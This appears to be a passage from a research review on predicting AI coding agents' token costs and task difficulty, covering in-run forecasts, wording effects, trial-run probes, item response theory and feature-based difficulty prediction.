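### Updating the forecast during the run

Ouyang and colleagues use small statistical models trained on the logs of earlier runs. They collected 11,712 runs by six language models for training and testing. After every call, the method updates its forecast of how many calls remain and how much text the language model will reread in each one.

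Before the run started, the method's average error was 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method in each setting. Once calls had been completed, its error was 27.8% lower. The advantage came from watching the run, since the early forecasts could use little information beyond the request itself. The method also needs examples of similar work. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates, until the researchers gave it 20 tasks of that kind to learn from.

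A forecast that improves during the run can still help with budgets. In a replay of 288 coding runs, Ouyang and colleagues used the forecasts to decide when to stop an agent. This took 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many runs reached their natural end. They didn't check how many of those runs had solved the task. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a similar system for saving energy on consumer devices. The system uses the number of tokens written at each step and how much successive steps repeat each other.

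### The same task in different words

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested how much a task's description affects the effort an agent spends on it. The experiment used one model, Kimi K3, and five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with 12 descriptions. The fullest description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of what the user needs and why), examples of correct behaviour and a list of requirements. Nine others left out one or more of these sections. The last two were the raw output of the failing tests and a prompt that contained the finished fix. Each description was run 15 times at each of three reasoning settings, for a total of 2,700 runs.

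Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average and the number of rounds by 16.4%, with no clear change in the success rate. The 90% interval for the cost increase is wide, from 5.1% to 58.7%, because the increase varied so much between tasks. It was between 13% and 24% on four tasks and 115% on the fifth. Without the fifth, the average would be about 18%.

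More detail didn't always help. Removing the requirements made no measurable difference. Removing the examples of correct behaviour made the agent take 7% more rounds, and no other single section clearly mattered. At the lowest reasoning setting, the agent spent less effort on four of the five tasks when given the raw test output than with any of the written descriptions, although the output was often longer. Smékal concludes that it helps to be concrete about which cases have to work.

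The prompt with the finished fix cost 5% to 19% as much as the full description. Part of this saving came from the prompt also telling the agent not to investigate or check anything, and Smékal leaves the result out of the averages. Still, it shows that effort depends partly on the instructions, so the effort a task requires is not well defined until those instructions are specified.

Among descriptions that people might really write, the wording affected cost less than the reasoning setting did. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the typical cost from 12 cents to 56 cents per run. The most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at the lowest setting, and 1.61 times as much at the highest.

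The wording can also affect which runs a budget cuts off. Smékal first used a limit of 60 rounds, which stopped runs with sparse descriptions most often. With a limit of 120, 108 of the 112 runs that had hit the first limit succeeded. Under the lower limit, sparse descriptions would have seemed to make the agent less capable, when in most cases they only made it take longer.

### What one trial run can predict

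Smékal also used the data to predict costs. The method learns from four tasks how expensive each combination of description and reasoning setting is relative to the others. It then runs the fifth task once, with the full description and the lowest reasoning setting, and scales up from there. If this probe costs $C_0$, and another combination cost $r$ times as much as the probe's combination on the earlier tasks (as a geometric mean), the predicted cost is

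$$\hat{C} = r\,C_0 .$$

If the probe costs 11 cents, the average in the study, and $r$ is 6, the prediction is 66 cents. Smékal found that multiplying predictions by 1.9 covered the true cost in 90% of cases, so a cautious budget would be about $1.25.

| Probe runs | Total cost of probes | Median error | Predictions within 50% of the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
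| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

One probe also raised the correlation between predicted and actual costs from 0.08 to 0.72. The 0.72 can't be fairly compared with the 0.39 that agents reached by estimating their own use, because Smékal's predictor only had to tell apart five tasks, with median costs ranging from 11 cents to $1.16.

A bigger limitation is that the probe is an attempt at the task. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the probe would usually have finished the job. The method is therefore useful for repeated work, such as a nightly check, but not for deciding whether to start a one-off task. It also provides little information about a task that the agent fails.

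### Estimating difficulty from who solved what

The Elo system, which chess players use, can rate a task's difficulty without measuring effort. Each attempt counts as a game between an agent and a task. The agent wins if it solves the task, and otherwise the task wins. The winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, and both change more when the winner beats a strong opponent. Tasks that defeat strong agents therefore end up with high ratings.

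Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, uses the same idea but usually fits all the results together. In its simplest form, agent $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, task $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the probability of success is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}} .$$

If ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, or about 2.7.

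For example, suppose agent A solves task 1 in 80% of its attempts and agent B solves it in 50%. Agent B also tries task 2 and solves it 20% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so we can set B's ability to 0. Task 1 then has a difficulty of 0, because B solves it half the time. A's odds on task 1 are 4 to 1, which gives A an ability of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. B's odds on task 2 are 1 to 4, so task 2 has a difficulty of 1.39. Since A's ability equals task 2's difficulty, the formula predicts that A will solve task 2 half the time, although A has never tried it.

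The method needs no unit of effort because it uses only successes and failures. A solved task counts the same whether it took 20 rounds or 2,000. But the resulting difficulty reflects everything that makes agents fail, including overly strict tests and tasks that can't be done at all, as Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*.

Difficulty scores are also hard to interpret, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converted them to human time. It used a version of the model that lets some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time ($R^2$ was 0.81), and each extra point of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then estimated human times for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, from the models' results alone,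 and 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded times. This could help with the shortage of people to time on long tasks, provided that models have already solved some of them.

### Why unsolved tasks have no score

If no agent has solved a task, the formula has no best answer. The probability that every agent fails is

$$\prod_j \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_j-\beta}},$$

which keeps rising towards 1 as the difficulty $\beta$ increases. The difficulty that fits the results best is therefore infinite. Researchers can get a finite number by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the score then depends heavily on that assumption. A task just beyond the best agent and an impossible one produce the same row of failures. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved.

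A new task is even harder to rate because it has no results. The only way to rate it is to compare its features with those of tasks that agents have tried.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) calculated the difficulty of tasks from four coding benchmarks. They had a language model rate each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to check the result. They used these ratings to predict the difficulty of tasks they had held back.

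They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC. It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline in this table knows each agent's or model's average success rate but nothing about the task:

| | Baseline | With ratings of the task | With difficulty calculated from all results |
|---|---|---|---|
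| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GSO (making software faster) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| SWE-bench Pro, trained only on other benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO, trained only on other benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The ratings help in every row, but they close only about a quarter to a half of the gap between the baseline and the last column. The ratings also use the known solution, which an unsolved task doesn't have. When Ge and colleagues left the solution out, accuracy barely changed on three benchmarks but fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on GSO, close to the baseline.

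AUC makes such predictions look better than they are, because a predictor can score well using only differences in strength between agents. In a collection of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer found that giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. They therefore tested whether predictors could correctly rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Their best predictor combined several kinds of features, including how uncertain small language models were about each word of a written plan for the task. Its rank correlation with measured difficulty was 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 on a new benchmark. The length of the task's text alone gave a correlation of about 0.1.

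Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, got better results with 45,769 software tasks, predicting whether an agent would solve a task at least once with an AUC of 0.863. They studied only one agent, so differences between agents can't have inflated this figure.

Features of the known solution, such as the number of separate places it edits, scored 0.846 on their own. The size and layout of the project's code, which anyone can measure in advance, scored 0.839. Features of the wording scored only 0.599.

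But the result for the project's code may be too optimistic. The tasks come from 1,553 projects, an average of about 29 per project, and Al-Haque and Johnson split them into training and test sets by task, not by project. The predictor could have learned to recognise projects on which the agent does well, which wouldn't help with a new project.

### Do rounds, tool calls or tokens improve the prediction?

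Measurements taken during a run help predict how much effort the task will take, but they aren't available before the run starts. In Ouyang and colleagues' forecasts, the length of the request was the most useful feature at the start. After a call had finished, the size of its input and the number of calls without progress were among the most useful.

The number of rounds in a run is a poor predictor of whether it succeeded. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks written by experts, found a correlation between rounds and scores of −0.15 to +0.17 within each of seven models, so rounds explained less than 3% of the variation in each model's scores. Rounds are also a poor guide to how models compare with each other. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 rounds and scored 63.7, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 160 and scored 67.3.

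The number of rounds one agent takes could still help predict how other agents will do on the same task. Huang and colleagues' work on depth comes closest to testing this. In that work, the number of rounds did not detectably improve the prediction once depth was known.

An estimate of how long a task takes a person is more useful for setting an agent's step limit in advance than for predicting whether the agent will succeed. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success was less closely related to human time. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour.
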